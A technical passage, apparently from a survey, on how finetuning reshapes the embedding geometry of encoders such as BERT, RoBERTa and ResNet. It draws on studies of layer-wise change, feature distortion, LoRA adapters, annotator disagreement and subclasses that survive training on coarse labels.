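Zhou and Srikumar also found that finetuning largely preserved the relative positions of the label clusters. For each layer of BERT-base, they correlated the distances between all pairs of labels (136 pairs for 17 parts of speech) after finetuning with those in the original encoder. In the higher layers, the correlation stayed above 0.5 on all four tasks for which they could calculate it.

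Labels that were far apart before finetuning tended to remain far apart, which is evidence that finetuning does not replace the pretrained arrangement with an arbitrary one. It also suggests that BERT-base, after only three passes through the training data, was well short of complete neural collapse, which would have erased the original order.

Zhou and Srikumar say that finetuning changes even the higher layers only "slightly". That understates the change if the correlation between label distances before and after finetuning is close to 0.5, because the original distances then explain only about a quarter of the variation in the new ones. A map with that correlation could still show which labels are broadly similar, but it would be unreliable for ranking particular pairs. The correlation is also unaffected by uniform stretching of the space, and it does not measure changes within a cluster.

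### Training items and held-out items

Zhou and Srikumar tested whether training and test items keep the same arrangement by running DirectProbe on each set separately and correlating the two lists of label distances. In BERT-small, which has 4 layers and 512 dimensions, the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.72 after finetuning on parts of speech, and from 0.82 to 0.44 after finetuning on preposition functions. The correlation fell in every case where they could calculate it both before and after finetuning.

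This is a problem for anyone who maps the same items used for finetuning. After finetuning, the distances between labels in the training set explain less than a fifth of the variation in the test set (a correlation of 0.44), compared with about two-thirds before.

Finetuning lowered accuracy in only one of the 25 combinations of encoder and task, preposition function in BERT-small, where it fell from 86.26% to 85.08%. Zhou and Srikumar conjecture that a large divergence between training and test items can harm performance. The evidence for this is weak. The drop amounts to about five of the 457 prepositions in the test set, and in BERT-base, accuracy on preposition roles rose from 74.49% to 81.14% even though the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.52.

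### Layers

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, measured change in every layer of BERT-base. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the cosine similarities among 5,000 individual tokens, rather than the distances between class means, in the original and finetuned encoders. A score of 1 means the pattern of similarities did not change. They averaged the results over three copies of BERT that they had pretrained separately, to make the results less dependent on one encoder.

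The layers nearest the input hardly changed on any task, but the depth of the changes varied:

- **MNLI**, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, changed BERT the least. Even the second-to-last layer scored 0.84 on Wikipedia sentences.
- **SQuAD**, which asks the model to find an answer in a passage, left the first seven layers close to the original. Similarity then dropped steeply.
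- **Dependency parsing**, which identifies the grammatical relations between words, changed the representation from the fourth or fifth layer upwards.

To test how many layers needed to change, Merchant and colleagues then froze the lower layers and finetuned the rest. Accuracy on MNLI fell significantly only when they froze the last two layers as well, while performance on SQuAD fell significantly if three or fewer layers could change. Parsing performance began to fall with fewer layers frozen. The layers that changed most were therefore roughly the ones each task needed.

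Part of the pattern may arise because parsing assigns a label to each word, whereas MNLI has one label for each pair of sentences. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT's word embeddings reveal a word's category in context, such as whether "Apple" is a company or a food. It found that finetuning changed the higher layers strongly for word-level tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, but less noticeably for sentence-level tasks such as recognising paraphrases.

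The small movements that finetuning causes in the lower layers may not affect the geometry much. Zhou and Srikumar plotted how far the centre of each part of speech moved. Along the plot's two axes, the movements ranged from −3 to 3 in the second layer and from −12 to 13 in the twelfth. The lower-layer centres also moved in similar directions, and points that all move in the same direction by the same amount stay the same distance apart.

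How much an encoder changes also depends on its pretraining. Hsu and colleagues used RSA on five encoders and found that changes began in the middle layers and grew towards the output. Clinical BioBERT, whose pretraining included hospital notes, changed least on average. TNLR, which was pretrained on general text with a different objective, changed most. Finetuning on the same labels can therefore preserve more of the original geometry in one encoder than in another.

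### From grammatical clusters to task clusters

In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) embedded the words in each task's training sentences and sorted each layer's embeddings into 600 clusters without using labels. They counted a cluster as grammatical if at least 95% of its words had the same part of speech, and as positive or negative if at least 95% of its words came from sentences with that label.

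The word "plot" can appear in both favourable and unfavourable film reviews. An encoder that groups words by grammar would put both occurrences with other nouns, while one that groups them by sentiment would put each occurrence with words from reviews of the same sentiment.

Durrani and colleagues found that finetuning BERT on sentiment shifted its clusters from parts of speech toward sentiment. Across all layers, the share of clusters that matched a part of speech fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, and in the final layers it dropped below 5%. The original encoder had no positive or negative clusters in any layer, but the finetuned one had them in its final layers. When the researchers finetuned BERT on parts of speech instead, the share of part-of-speech clusters in the final layers rose to about 84%, compared with at most 23% in any layer of the original.

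ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer, changed more. Sentiment clusters appeared from the third layer upwards, and the share of clusters that matched a category of meaning fell from 27.3% to 5.3%. ALBERT probably changed more because finetuning cannot change its upper layers without also changing its lower ones.

Finetuning on MNLI did not produce clusters that matched its labels. Single words often reveal sentiment, but whether one sentence follows from another depends on how the two relate. Looking for clusters of words may therefore be the wrong way to detect what finetuning on MNLI changes.

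The clusters came from training sentences, so memorised labels may account for some of them. But the clusters also contained words that influenced predictions on other sentences. Adding a word from one of BERT's five most effective sentiment clusters to the start of a test sentence reversed the prediction 41% to 45% of the time. With ALBERT finetuned to detect hate speech, such words turned up to 91.5% of non-toxic predictions into toxic ones, but never did the reverse.

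The loss of grammatical clusters seems to conflict with the results of Merchant and colleagues, who probed BERT for eight kinds of linguistic information. Their probe for parts of speech scored 97.5 out of 100 before finetuning, 97.4 after finetuning on MNLI and 96.0 after finetuning on SQuAD, compared with 83.9 on an encoder with random weights. Most other scores also fell only slightly, although finetuning on parsing raised the score for identifying phrases by 4.4 points.

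Both results can be true because a probe can detect a difference between nouns and verbs that is too small to affect the clusters once sentiment dominates. After finetuning, an analyst with labels could still recover the parts of speech, but would probably not discover them from the clusters.

### Text unlike the training data

Finetuning changes an encoder's representations of some kinds of text more than others. Merchant and colleagues repeated their layer comparison with new examples from MNLI and SQuAD, and found much larger changes than with Wikipedia sentences. The changes were about as large for new examples as for those in the training sets. The effect of finetuning therefore extended to new text of the same kind, but only weakly to other text.

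This result is compatible with the divergence between training and test items in Zhou and Srikumar's experiments. An encoder can memorise the 4,282 training items in the preposition tasks more easily than the more than 433,000 sentence pairs in MNLI. The measurements also differ, because RSA on tokens compares the whole pattern of similarities with that in the original encoder, while DirectProbe's distances depend on the few items at the edges of each cluster.

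Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, offer an explanation for uneven change. They analyse a network with two linear layers. The first turns an input $x$ into an embedding $Bx$, and the second multiplies the embedding by output weights $v$ to give a prediction, $v^{\top}Bx$. For a training item with correct answer $y$, the squared error is $(v^{\top}Bx - y)^2$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $B$ by

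$$\Delta B = 2\eta\,(y - v^{\top}Bx)\, v\, x^{\top}$$

The embedding of any other input $u$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta B\, u = 2\eta\,(y - v^{\top}Bx)\,(x^{\top}u)\, v$$

The factor $x^{\top}u$ is zero when $u$ is orthogonal to $x$, so if $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, finetuning never changes the embedding of $u$. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change in embeddings feature distortion.

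For example, suppose the correct answer for an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The pretrained encoder maps each input to the number $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. This embedding is ideal because doubling it gives the correct answer. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, whose answer is 2.

A linear probe leaves the encoder alone and learns $v = 2$, which is correct for every input. Finetuning, starting from $v = 0$, changes $v$ and $b_1$ together. With very small steps and an error of $r = 2 - vb_1$, they change at the rates

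$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2r\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = 2r\,v$$

Multiplying the first rate by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ gives the same result, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of −1. Training stops when $vb_1 = 2$. Together, these two conditions give $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$, while $b_2$ is still 1:

| Method | Embedding of (1, 0) | Prediction | Embedding of (0, 1) | Prediction |
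|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Finetuning | 1.60 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |

The correct answer is 2 for both inputs. After finetuning, the model fits the training input but gets the other one wrong. Finetuning also separates the two inputs' embeddings, which were previously identical. An analyst who mapped the finetuned embeddings might conclude that the inputs are different in kind, when the only relevant difference is that one of them resembles the training data.

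Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks of this type. If the pretrained features are good enough and the new data extend beyond the directions in the training data, finetuning from random output weights has some error on the new data throughout training, so stopping early does not eliminate it. But if the pretrained features are imperfect, finetuning does better than a linear probe on new items from the same source as the training data.

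They suggest training the output layer first and then finetuning everything. In the example, finetuning then starts at $v = 2$, where the error is already zero, so it changes nothing. On real data some error remains, but finetuning should still change the encoder less.

Their experiments used image encoders and ten pairs of datasets in which the test images differed from the training images. In one, the training photographs of bears showed black bears and sloth bears, and the test photographs showed brown bears and polar bears. Average accuracy was as follows:

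| Method | New images from the training source | Images from a different source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Finetuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe, then finetuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The linear probe beat finetuning on eight of the ten different sources. The exceptions were two datasets whose makers had tried to reproduce the original closely. Finetuning also did better when Kumar and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with a weaker pretrained encoder (71% against 66%), as the theory predicts.

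On the animal photographs, embeddings moved an average of 0.0188 for images from the training source and 0.0167 for the others. This difference supports the theory, but embeddings of the unfamiliar animals still moved 89% as far. Real photographs are not at right angles to one another, and a polar bear, for example, shares many visual features with a black bear. When the output layer was trained first, both distances fell to about 0.001.

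For text, the larger changes that Merchant and colleagues found on MNLI and SQuAD fit this explanation but do not test it directly. An analyst should still be careful when only part of a dataset resembles the finetuning data. If someone finetunes an encoder on a shop's reviews of sports equipment and then maps all the shop's reviews, the embeddings of the sports reviews may move further than those of the cooking reviews, and some of the distance between the two groups may come from finetuning.

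### Training without class labels

Much of this reshaping depends on the training objective. *Less is More* (2025) finetuned RoBERTa-base by masked prediction, which uses no class labels, and measured local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which an embedding's neighbours vary. This dimension fell on new text from the finetuning dataset, a collection of dialogues, but hardly changed on Wikipedia and Reddit text. Finetuning can therefore change the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar text unevenly even without class labels.

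In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) finetuned the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 with contrastive training. They collected 3.3 million training pairs from two dictionaries, each made up of two synonyms or a term and its definition. Training lasted 8,000 steps with batches of 16, so it used only some of the pairs.

They measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs of texts. Their other measure, effective rank, estimates how many directions the embeddings use. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the table of embeddings, which measure its extent along each direction, then

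$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Embeddings spread equally over 10 directions have an effective rank of 10. If one direction dominates, the effective rank is close to 1.

Some versions of the encoder also learned from hard negatives, which are wrong definitions that closely resemble the right one. For example, one rule inserts "not" into a definition, and another replaces a word with its opposite. Some versions pooled the last layer alone, while others used a weighted average of the last four:

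| Training | Layers pooled | Anisotropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | Last | 0.126 | 247.0 |
| Pairs and hard negatives | Last | 0.012 | 247.2 |
| None (frozen) | Last four | 0.303 | 177.0 |
| Pairs only | Last four | 0.166 | 193.9 |
| Pairs and hard negatives | Last four | 0.015 | 239.4 |

With last-layer pooling, random texts became much less similar to each other while the effective rank stayed near 247. Mohr and colleagues conclude that finetuning recalibrates the space without expanding it. This fits the first two rows well, but in the last three the effective rank rose from 177.0 to 239.4. Part of that rise may come from the pooling, because the trained versions also learned how much weight to give each layer. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the hard negatives, which account for most of the fall in anisotropy.

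This outcome differs greatly from the two dominant directions that Hsu and colleagues found after training on two or three labels. A likely reason is that contrastive training on a dictionary has to separate thousands of concepts, which takes many directions, while three labels need only two. The starting points also differ. The encoder used by Mohr and colleagues had already been trained contrastively on a billion sentence pairs, so finetuning a plain BERT on the same dictionary might change its effective rank. Each version was also trained only once.

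Items can change neighbours even when the effective rank is stable. Mohr and colleagues tested how often a phrase's nearest neighbour, among 4,000 candidates, was its correct paraphrase. After training with hard negatives, the rate rose from 33.2% to 40.3% for phrases like "red car", where the adjective adds a property, but fell from 35.6% to 19.4% for phrases like "electric car", where the reader has to infer a relation between the words. Across all phrase types, the rate barely changed, from 23.5% to 23.4%.

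One of the worst failures was "community cup". The finetuned encoder placed it close to "city cup" (cosine similarity 0.90) and ranked the correct paraphrase, "container owned by local communities", only 864th. Dictionary pairs show an encoder which expressions mean the same thing, but they contain little information about how "community" relates to "cup".

Finetuning improved the distinctions it targeted. The frozen encoder scored a correct definition above its negated version only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training with hard negatives raised this to 98%, compared with 53% for training on pairs alone. The same rules created the wrong definitions for both training and testing, so the result does not show that the encoder understands negation in general.

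### Large language models and low-rank adapters

Recent work often measures change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the embeddings of the same items before and after finetuning, with one row per item and each column shifted to average zero. The linear version, which *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) uses to compare protein models layer by layer, is

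$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets of embeddings have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and uniform scaling.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used CKA to compare the representations of four large language models before and after finetuning. The later layers changed most in every model and on every task. Merchant and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, a much older model. Embeddings from an earlier layer of a finetuned model are therefore probably closer to the pretrained geometry than those from a later layer.

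Many people who adapt large models no longer change all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each chosen weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $B$ has $r$ columns, the added term $BAx$ can change the layer's output in at most $r$ directions, and $r$ is called the rank. The original weights stay frozen, but the embeddings still depend on the labels if $A$ and $B$ were trained on them.

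*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compared a base model's representations with those of the adapted model and with the adapter's contribution alone. CKA between the base and adapted representations stayed above 0.93 in every layer and at every rank tested. The adapter's contribution was much less similar to the base representation, with a CKA of 0.05 to 0.08 in the middle layers and 0.55 to 0.69 in the deep layers. The paper concludes that the adapter adds a small change with its own geometry.

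A CKA above 0.93 does not guarantee that the structure an analyst cares about is intact, because large differences between items dominate the score. Take the four groups of customer reviews, 4 units apart by topic and 1 unit apart by tone. If finetuning removed tone completely, so that praise and complaints had identical embeddings, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{16^2}{\sqrt{16^2 + 1^2} \times 16} \approx 0.998$$

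If finetuning doubled the distance between praise and complaints instead, CKA would be 0.98.

Labels can reshape the embedding space even when the adapter has a low rank, because separating three labels takes only two directions, and even a small adapter can supply those. To find out whether an adapter has changed a particular distinction, an analyst would have to measure the distances between the relevant groups with and without the adapter.

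## Does the data's own structure survive training on labels?

Finetuning can make a distinction hard to see without removing it, as it did with the preposition functions in BERT-base. A probe could still recover the distinction after finetuning, but the distinction had less influence than before on which items lay near each other overall.

The distinction between structure surviving and structure dominating helps to reconcile two experiments that seem to conflict. In one, an encoder finetuned on offensive tweets sorted even the most disputed tweets into regions with a single predicted label. In the other, researchers recovered ten classes of photograph from a network trained with only five labels.

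### Tweets that divided the annotators

In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) finetuned RoBERTa-Large on English tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US election and racial justice. Five people had judged whether each tweet was offensive, and the majority vote became the training label. A tweet that only three found offensive therefore got the same label as one that all five found offensive, and the encoder received no information about the disagreement.

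Rair and colleagues took the final [CLS] vectors of 3,057 test tweets and analysed them with Mapper, a method from topology that summarises a cloud of points as a graph. Mapper has four steps:

1. **Lens.** Give each embedding a single number, such as its position along the direction of greatest variance.
2. **Cover.** Divide the range of these numbers into overlapping intervals (here 40 intervals with 30% overlap), so that some tweets fall into two of them.
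3. **Local clustering.** Within each interval, cluster the tweets by their distances in the full 1,024-dimensional space. Each cluster becomes a node of the graph.
4. **Graph.** Draw an edge between two nodes if they share a tweet.

If one interval has a cluster of tweets A, B and C, and the next has a cluster of C and D, an edge joins the two clusters because they share C. Clusters linked by a chain of edges form a connected component. Two tweets can have the same lens value and still end up in different components, because the clustering uses all 1,024 dimensions.

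Rair and colleagues called a component pure if at least 90% of its tweets had the same label. They calculated purity twice, once with the model's predictions and once with the annotators' majority labels, and averaged the results over six lenses:

| Annotators who agreed | Test tweets | Model's accuracy | Components pure by prediction | Components pure by majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 856 | 61.5% | 98.0% | 31.5% |
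| 4 of 5 | 909 | 82.2% | 98.0% | 54.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 1,292 | 95.4% | 99.5% | 81.8% |

One study concludes that finetuned models make confident predictions even in regions where people disagree. For example, three of five annotators found a tweet accusing Florida's governor of trying to kill people offensive, but the model predicted "non-offensive" with 96.4% confidence.

### How much of the purity is built in

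The model computes each prediction from the same [CLS] vector that Mapper clusters. Tweets with nearly identical vectors get nearly identical scores, so they get the same prediction unless they lie close to the decision boundary. Some of the 98% is therefore a result of how the measure is constructed.

The low purity by majority label may add little to what the accuracy already shows. Suppose a component contains three tweets with the same prediction, and the model's errors are independent. The component is pure by majority label only if all three predictions are right or all three are wrong. For the most disputed tweets, the probability is

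$$0.615^3 + 0.385^3 \approx 0.29$$

The same calculation gives 56% for tweets on which four annotators agreed and 87% for unanimous tweets. The reported figures are 31.5%, 54.8% and 81.8%. Real components vary in size, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows that falling accuracy alone can produce this pattern. The disputed tweets are also split almost evenly between the two majority labels (45% are offensive, compared with 21% of the unanimous tweets), so fewer groups would be pure by chance.

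High purity by prediction is not guaranteed, however. BERT-base was about as accurate as RoBERTa-Large on the most disputed tweets (60.7%), but only 59.2% of its components were pure by prediction. The 98% therefore shows that few of RoBERTa-Large's components straddle the decision boundary. The result is also less general than Rair and colleagues suggest when they describe near-perfect purity across models.

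Training a probe on the frozen embeddings and measuring the components' purity by its predictions would show how much of this geometry comes from finetuning, but Rair and colleagues do not report this comparison. They compare the original and finetuned encoders on three other measures, including purity by majority label and the share of edges that join nodes with the same majority label. Both rose after finetuning, but least for the most disputed tweets. The labels of those tweets were therefore already mixed before finetuning, and finetuning slightly reduced the mixing.

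The third measure is the share of tweets that the clustering step discards as noise. With the lens that runs from one class mean to the other, this share rose from 20.1% to 26.6% for the most disputed tweets and from 8.3% to 20.0% for the unanimous ones. Rair and colleagues note that such lenses tend to lose tweets near the boundary. Discarding them makes the remaining components look purer.

None of these measures tests whether the disagreement survives finetuning. A direct test would train a probe to distinguish tweets with three-to-two votes from unanimous ones, using the embeddings from before and after finetuning. Some of this information is likely to be lost, because cross-entropy loss has its strongest effect on uncertain items, and tweets that divide people are likely to be among them. Training moves such items towards one side or the other, which can leave a gap where the embeddings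 used to vary gradually.

The graphs may also contain surviving structure that the purity scores do not measure. On a two-dimensional map, the offensive tweets formed one compact cluster, but Mapper divided them into several regions. The regions could correspond to different subjects, such as the election and COVID-19, or they could result from the settings, because using more intervals breaks the graph into more pieces. Rair and colleagues leave open whether the regions are meaningful.

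### Photographs with merged and split labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, created a deliberate mismatch between the labels and the data. They used CIFAR-10, whose ten classes serve as a known structure, and trained networks from scratch on two altered versions:

- **Coarse labels.** They merged the ten classes into five pairs: airplane and dog, automobile and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, deer and truck.
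- **Fine labels.** They split each class at random into two, which made 20 labels. Nothing in the photographs distinguishes one half of the dogs from the other.

They then made a table of the average squared distance between the embeddings of every two original classes:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_i n_j} \sum_{u \in i} \sum_{v \in j} \lVert h_u - h_v \rVert^2$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of photographs in class $i$. The diagonal entries $D_{ii}$ are distances within a class. For the coarse labels, the possible patterns and the actual one were as follows:

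| Distance | If only the photographs mattered | If only the labels mattered | In the trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to dog | Small | Small | Smallest |
| Dog to airplane (same label) | Large | Small | Small, but larger than dog to dog |
| Dog to cat (different labels) | Large | Large | Large |

Early in training, dogs moved close to other dogs while airplanes were still far away, although the labels treated dogs and airplanes as one class. The merged classes came together later. With the fine labels, the two random halves of each class were close together early on and then moved apart, which was possible only because the network memorised which photographs had which label. Even at the end, some of the original ten-class pattern remained. An encoder saved early in training may therefore show more of the data's own structure than the final one.

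By the usual measures, the embeddings trained on coarse labels had undergone neural collapse into five clusters. To test whether the ten original classes were still recoverable, Yang and colleagues used a procedure that combines clustering with a probe:

1. Take the training embeddings for one coarse label and reduce them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a mapping method that tries to keep near neighbours together.
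2. Use k-means to divide the result into two clusters.
3. Do the same for the other four coarse labels, which gives ten clusters in total.
4. Train a linear probe on the original embeddings, using the ten clusters as labels.
5. Test the probe on new photographs, matching clusters to class names in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

The probe reached over 93% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The procedure was given the correct number of clusters and used the most favourable matching of clusters to names, but these advantages cannot explain the result. If the clusters had been unrelated to the original classes, a probe that always identified the right pair would still have scored only about 50%. The subclasses also remained visible on t-SNE maps after 1,000 passes through the training data.

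Having to know the number of clusters matters more in exploratory work, because someone exploring an unfamiliar dataset usually doesn't know whether a label contains two subgroups, five or none. Other researchers treat recovering fine classes from coarse labels as a task in its own right, but *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (2024) and *Fine-grained Category Discovery under Coarse-grained supervision with Hierarchical Weighted Self-contrastive Learning* (2022), which concerns texts, both assume that the number of fine classes is known or can be estimated.

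### Recoverable but nearly invisible

The customer reviews show how embeddings can appear to collapse and still contain subclasses. Suppose that the reviews in each of the four groups have a spread of 0.1, and that finetuning on topic shrinks the distance between tones from 1 to 0.01. Whether tone survives depends on what happens to the spread:

| | Frozen | Finetuned, spread shrinks equally | Finetuned, spread shrinks less |
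|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between topics | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Distance between tones | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Spread within each group | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Tone's share of the variance among group means | 5.9% | 0.0006% | 0.0006% |
| Distance between tones, in spreads | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Reviews nearer to the wrong tone | Almost none | Almost none | 31% |

In the finetuned embeddings, the topics are about 400 times as far apart as praise and complaints, so k-means with two clusters would find only the topics. In the middle column, however, an analyst who clustered the reviews of each topic separately would recover tone almost perfectly, and so could a linear probe.

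The middle column shows the result if finetuning multiplies every difference along the tone direction by 0.01, so that differences between tones and within each tone shrink together. The right-hand column has nearly the same overall distances, but tone is much harder to recover. A measure based on overall distances cannot distinguish these cases, so a low score is weak evidence that finetuning has destroyed a distinction.

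Yang and colleagues found ten classes because they looked within each coarse label, and t-SNE enlarged the small gaps there. Rair and colleagues used Mapper and purity scores to examine how whole regions line up with two labels. Both results could hold for the same encoder.

Averaging can also reveal weak structure among the labels themselves. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) examined networks trained on ImageNet, whose classes belong to broader categories such as animals. The classes formed separate clusters on a map of individual photographs, with no sign of the broader categories. On a map of the class means, the categories gradually faded but were still visible at the end of training. The paper suggests that averaging reduces noise. The average of 100 photographs has a tenth of the random scatter of a single one, so small but consistent differences between classes become visible.

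### Which differences survive

The data's own structure is more likely to survive training when a single label covers both dogs and airplanes. The two have little in common, so a network probably has to learn what each looks like before it can give them the same label. Real labels usually group similar things, which a network may be able to recognise by features they share.

Yang and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 natural groups of five. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 groups and mapped the embeddings within each. Among the vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the invertebrates, crabs and lobsters were mixed together but separate from the other three classes. When Yang and colleagues merged the 100 classes at random instead, the classes within each group separated much better.

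This limit matters because someone looking for hidden subgroups within a diagnosis is looking for small differences between similar cases. It also fits Hui and colleagues' finding that more collapsed networks were worse at relearning merged classes. But the maps do not prove that the coarse labels caused crabs and lobsters to mix. A network trained on all 100 classes might also separate them poorly, and random merging rarely puts crabs and lobsters under the same label, so it does not test that pair.

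DenseNet gave results similar to ResNet's, but VGG, an older design, did not. In VGG, merged classes came together at about the same time as photographs of a single class, and the original classes within a label were indistinguishable even early in training. Yang and colleagues had no explanation for this. They also found that the learning rate and weight decay affected how strongly the structure survived.

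Subclasses can provably survive training on labels in one idealised case. The data form four round clusters whose centres lie at right angles to each other, and each label covers two clusters. A network with one hidden layer learns by gradient descent while its output weights stay fixed. After a certain number of steps, with high probability, two items from the same cluster have much closer embeddings than two items from different clusters with the same label.

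Training makes the network far more sensitive to differences between clusters than to differences within them, because all the items in a cluster push the network's weights in the direction of their shared centre. Only the item itself pushes the weights in the direction of its random deviation from that centre.

The proof requires many more dimensions than items. In Yang and colleagues' example, the number of items grows as $d^{0.32}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Ignoring constants, 100 items would need about 1.8 million dimensions. The proof also covers only a limited number of training steps, so it does not show that the clusters would remain distinct if training continued indefinitely.

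### Hidden subclasses in finetuned classifiers

The CIFAR networks started from random weights and trained for about 350 passes through the data. Finetuning is usually much shorter, so differences within a label have less time to shrink.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, provide more direct evidence about finetuning. To find unlabeled subgroups on which a classifier performs badly, they trained the classifier on the ordinary labels and then clustered its embeddings within each label. For three of their four datasets, they finetuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. For the fourth, they trained a small network from scratch to tell digits below five from the rest, after removing most of the eights.

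There was reason to expect poorly classified subgroups to be recoverable. If two subgroups with the same label had identically distributed embeddings, the classifier would be equally accurate on both, so a gap in accuracy implies that their embeddings differ to some extent. The CIFAR experiment shows that subclasses can also remain distinct without such a gap.

The table shows how well the best cluster matched each subgroup. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that the cluster contains.

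| Subgroup | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eights among the high digits | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Waterbirds photographed on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Landbirds photographed on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Benign skin lesions without a coloured patch in the picture | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Men among blond celebrities | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |

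The skin lesions are the clearest case of structure surviving finetuning. The classifier was trained only on the labels "benign" and "malignant", but its embeddings separated benign pictures with a coloured patch from those without. When Sohoni and colleagues combined the clusters without patches, they identified the benign pictures without patches with precision above 0.99 and recall above 0.97. In 70% of the runs, they also found a cluster they had not set out to find, made up mostly of lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose. The patches may have survived so well because they help predict the label, making the benign pictures that contain them very easy to classify.

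The results for birds and celebrities are weaker. A precision of 0.19 means that about four-fifths of the cluster did not belong to the subgroup, although 0.19 is still almost four times the subgroup's share of its class. For these two datasets, Sohoni and colleagues clustered the embeddings along only the direction that runs across the decision boundary. They acknowledge that this largely amounts to picking out the items the classifier gets wrong. The low precision therefore doesn't show that the other directions had lost the subgroups.

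Later work by Hill and colleagues suggests that finetuned embeddings retain information that the output layer underuses. The researchers finetuned a network on the same bird and celebrity collections, then froze it and retrained only the output layer on held-out items. Accuracy on the worst-classified subgroup improved when the held-out items had a better balance of subgroups than the original training set. The embeddings had not changed, so they must already have contained information about the birds that the original output layer had given too little weight relative to the background.

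### Comparing finetuned and frozen embeddings

Sohoni and colleagues also clustered frozen embeddings from BiT, an image encoder pretrained on a very large collection. For blond men, precision rose from 0.14 to 0.93, while recall fell from 0.88 to 0.68. Among non-blond celebrities, the BiT clusters separated men from women with about 95% accuracy. But on the other three datasets, the frozen embeddings did worse than those of the trained classifiers; the eights, for example, never formed their own cluster.

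This comparison on real data favours neither approach overall. Sex is a prominent difference between portraits, so a general encoder represents it strongly, whereas training a classifier on hair colour does less to encourage this. Other subgroups became easier to find after training on the task. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because BiT had different pretraining, and Sohoni and colleagues clustered its full embeddings but used only a single direction for the finetuned celebrity classifier. A cleaner test would apply the same clustering method to one encoder before and after finetuning.

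The comparison also showed that finetuning can make clusters tidier without making them better match the structure an analyst is looking for, so tidiness is an unreliable basis for choosing an encoder. The silhouette score, a common measure of tidiness, compares each item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. BiT scored much lower than the finetuned encoder on every dataset, including the celebrity photographs, where BiT's clusters matched the hidden subgroups far better.

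### A large test from a pretrained start

In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested on a much larger scale whether the data's own structure survives training on labels. They further trained a pretrained CLIP encoder on 214 million images of organisms from about 952,000 taxa, mostly species. Contrastive training matched each image with a text giving the organism's biological classification. The texts did not mention whether an animal was young or adult, male or female.

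These differences became easier to recognise as the amount of training data increased. Gu and colleagues measured separation with the Fisher discriminant ratio:

$$\frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

This ratio compares the distance between two groups with their spread, so it measures whether the difference between them survives, not whether it is the main difference in the embeddings. In the table of reviews, the ratio for tone is 50 in the frozen encoder and remains 50 after finetuning, since the distance and the spread shrink by the same factor. For the organisms, the ratio rose with more training data.

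The differences within a species also became mostly perpendicular to the differences between species. Gu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Let $\mu_k$ be the prototype of species $k$, and let $\delta$ be the difference between an image's embedding and the prototype of its own species. If the prototypes are nearly perpendicular, $\delta$ affects the loss mainly through the products $\mu_k \cdot \delta$. These products are zero when $\delta$ is perpendicular to every prototype, so removing $\delta$ would do little to reduce the loss.

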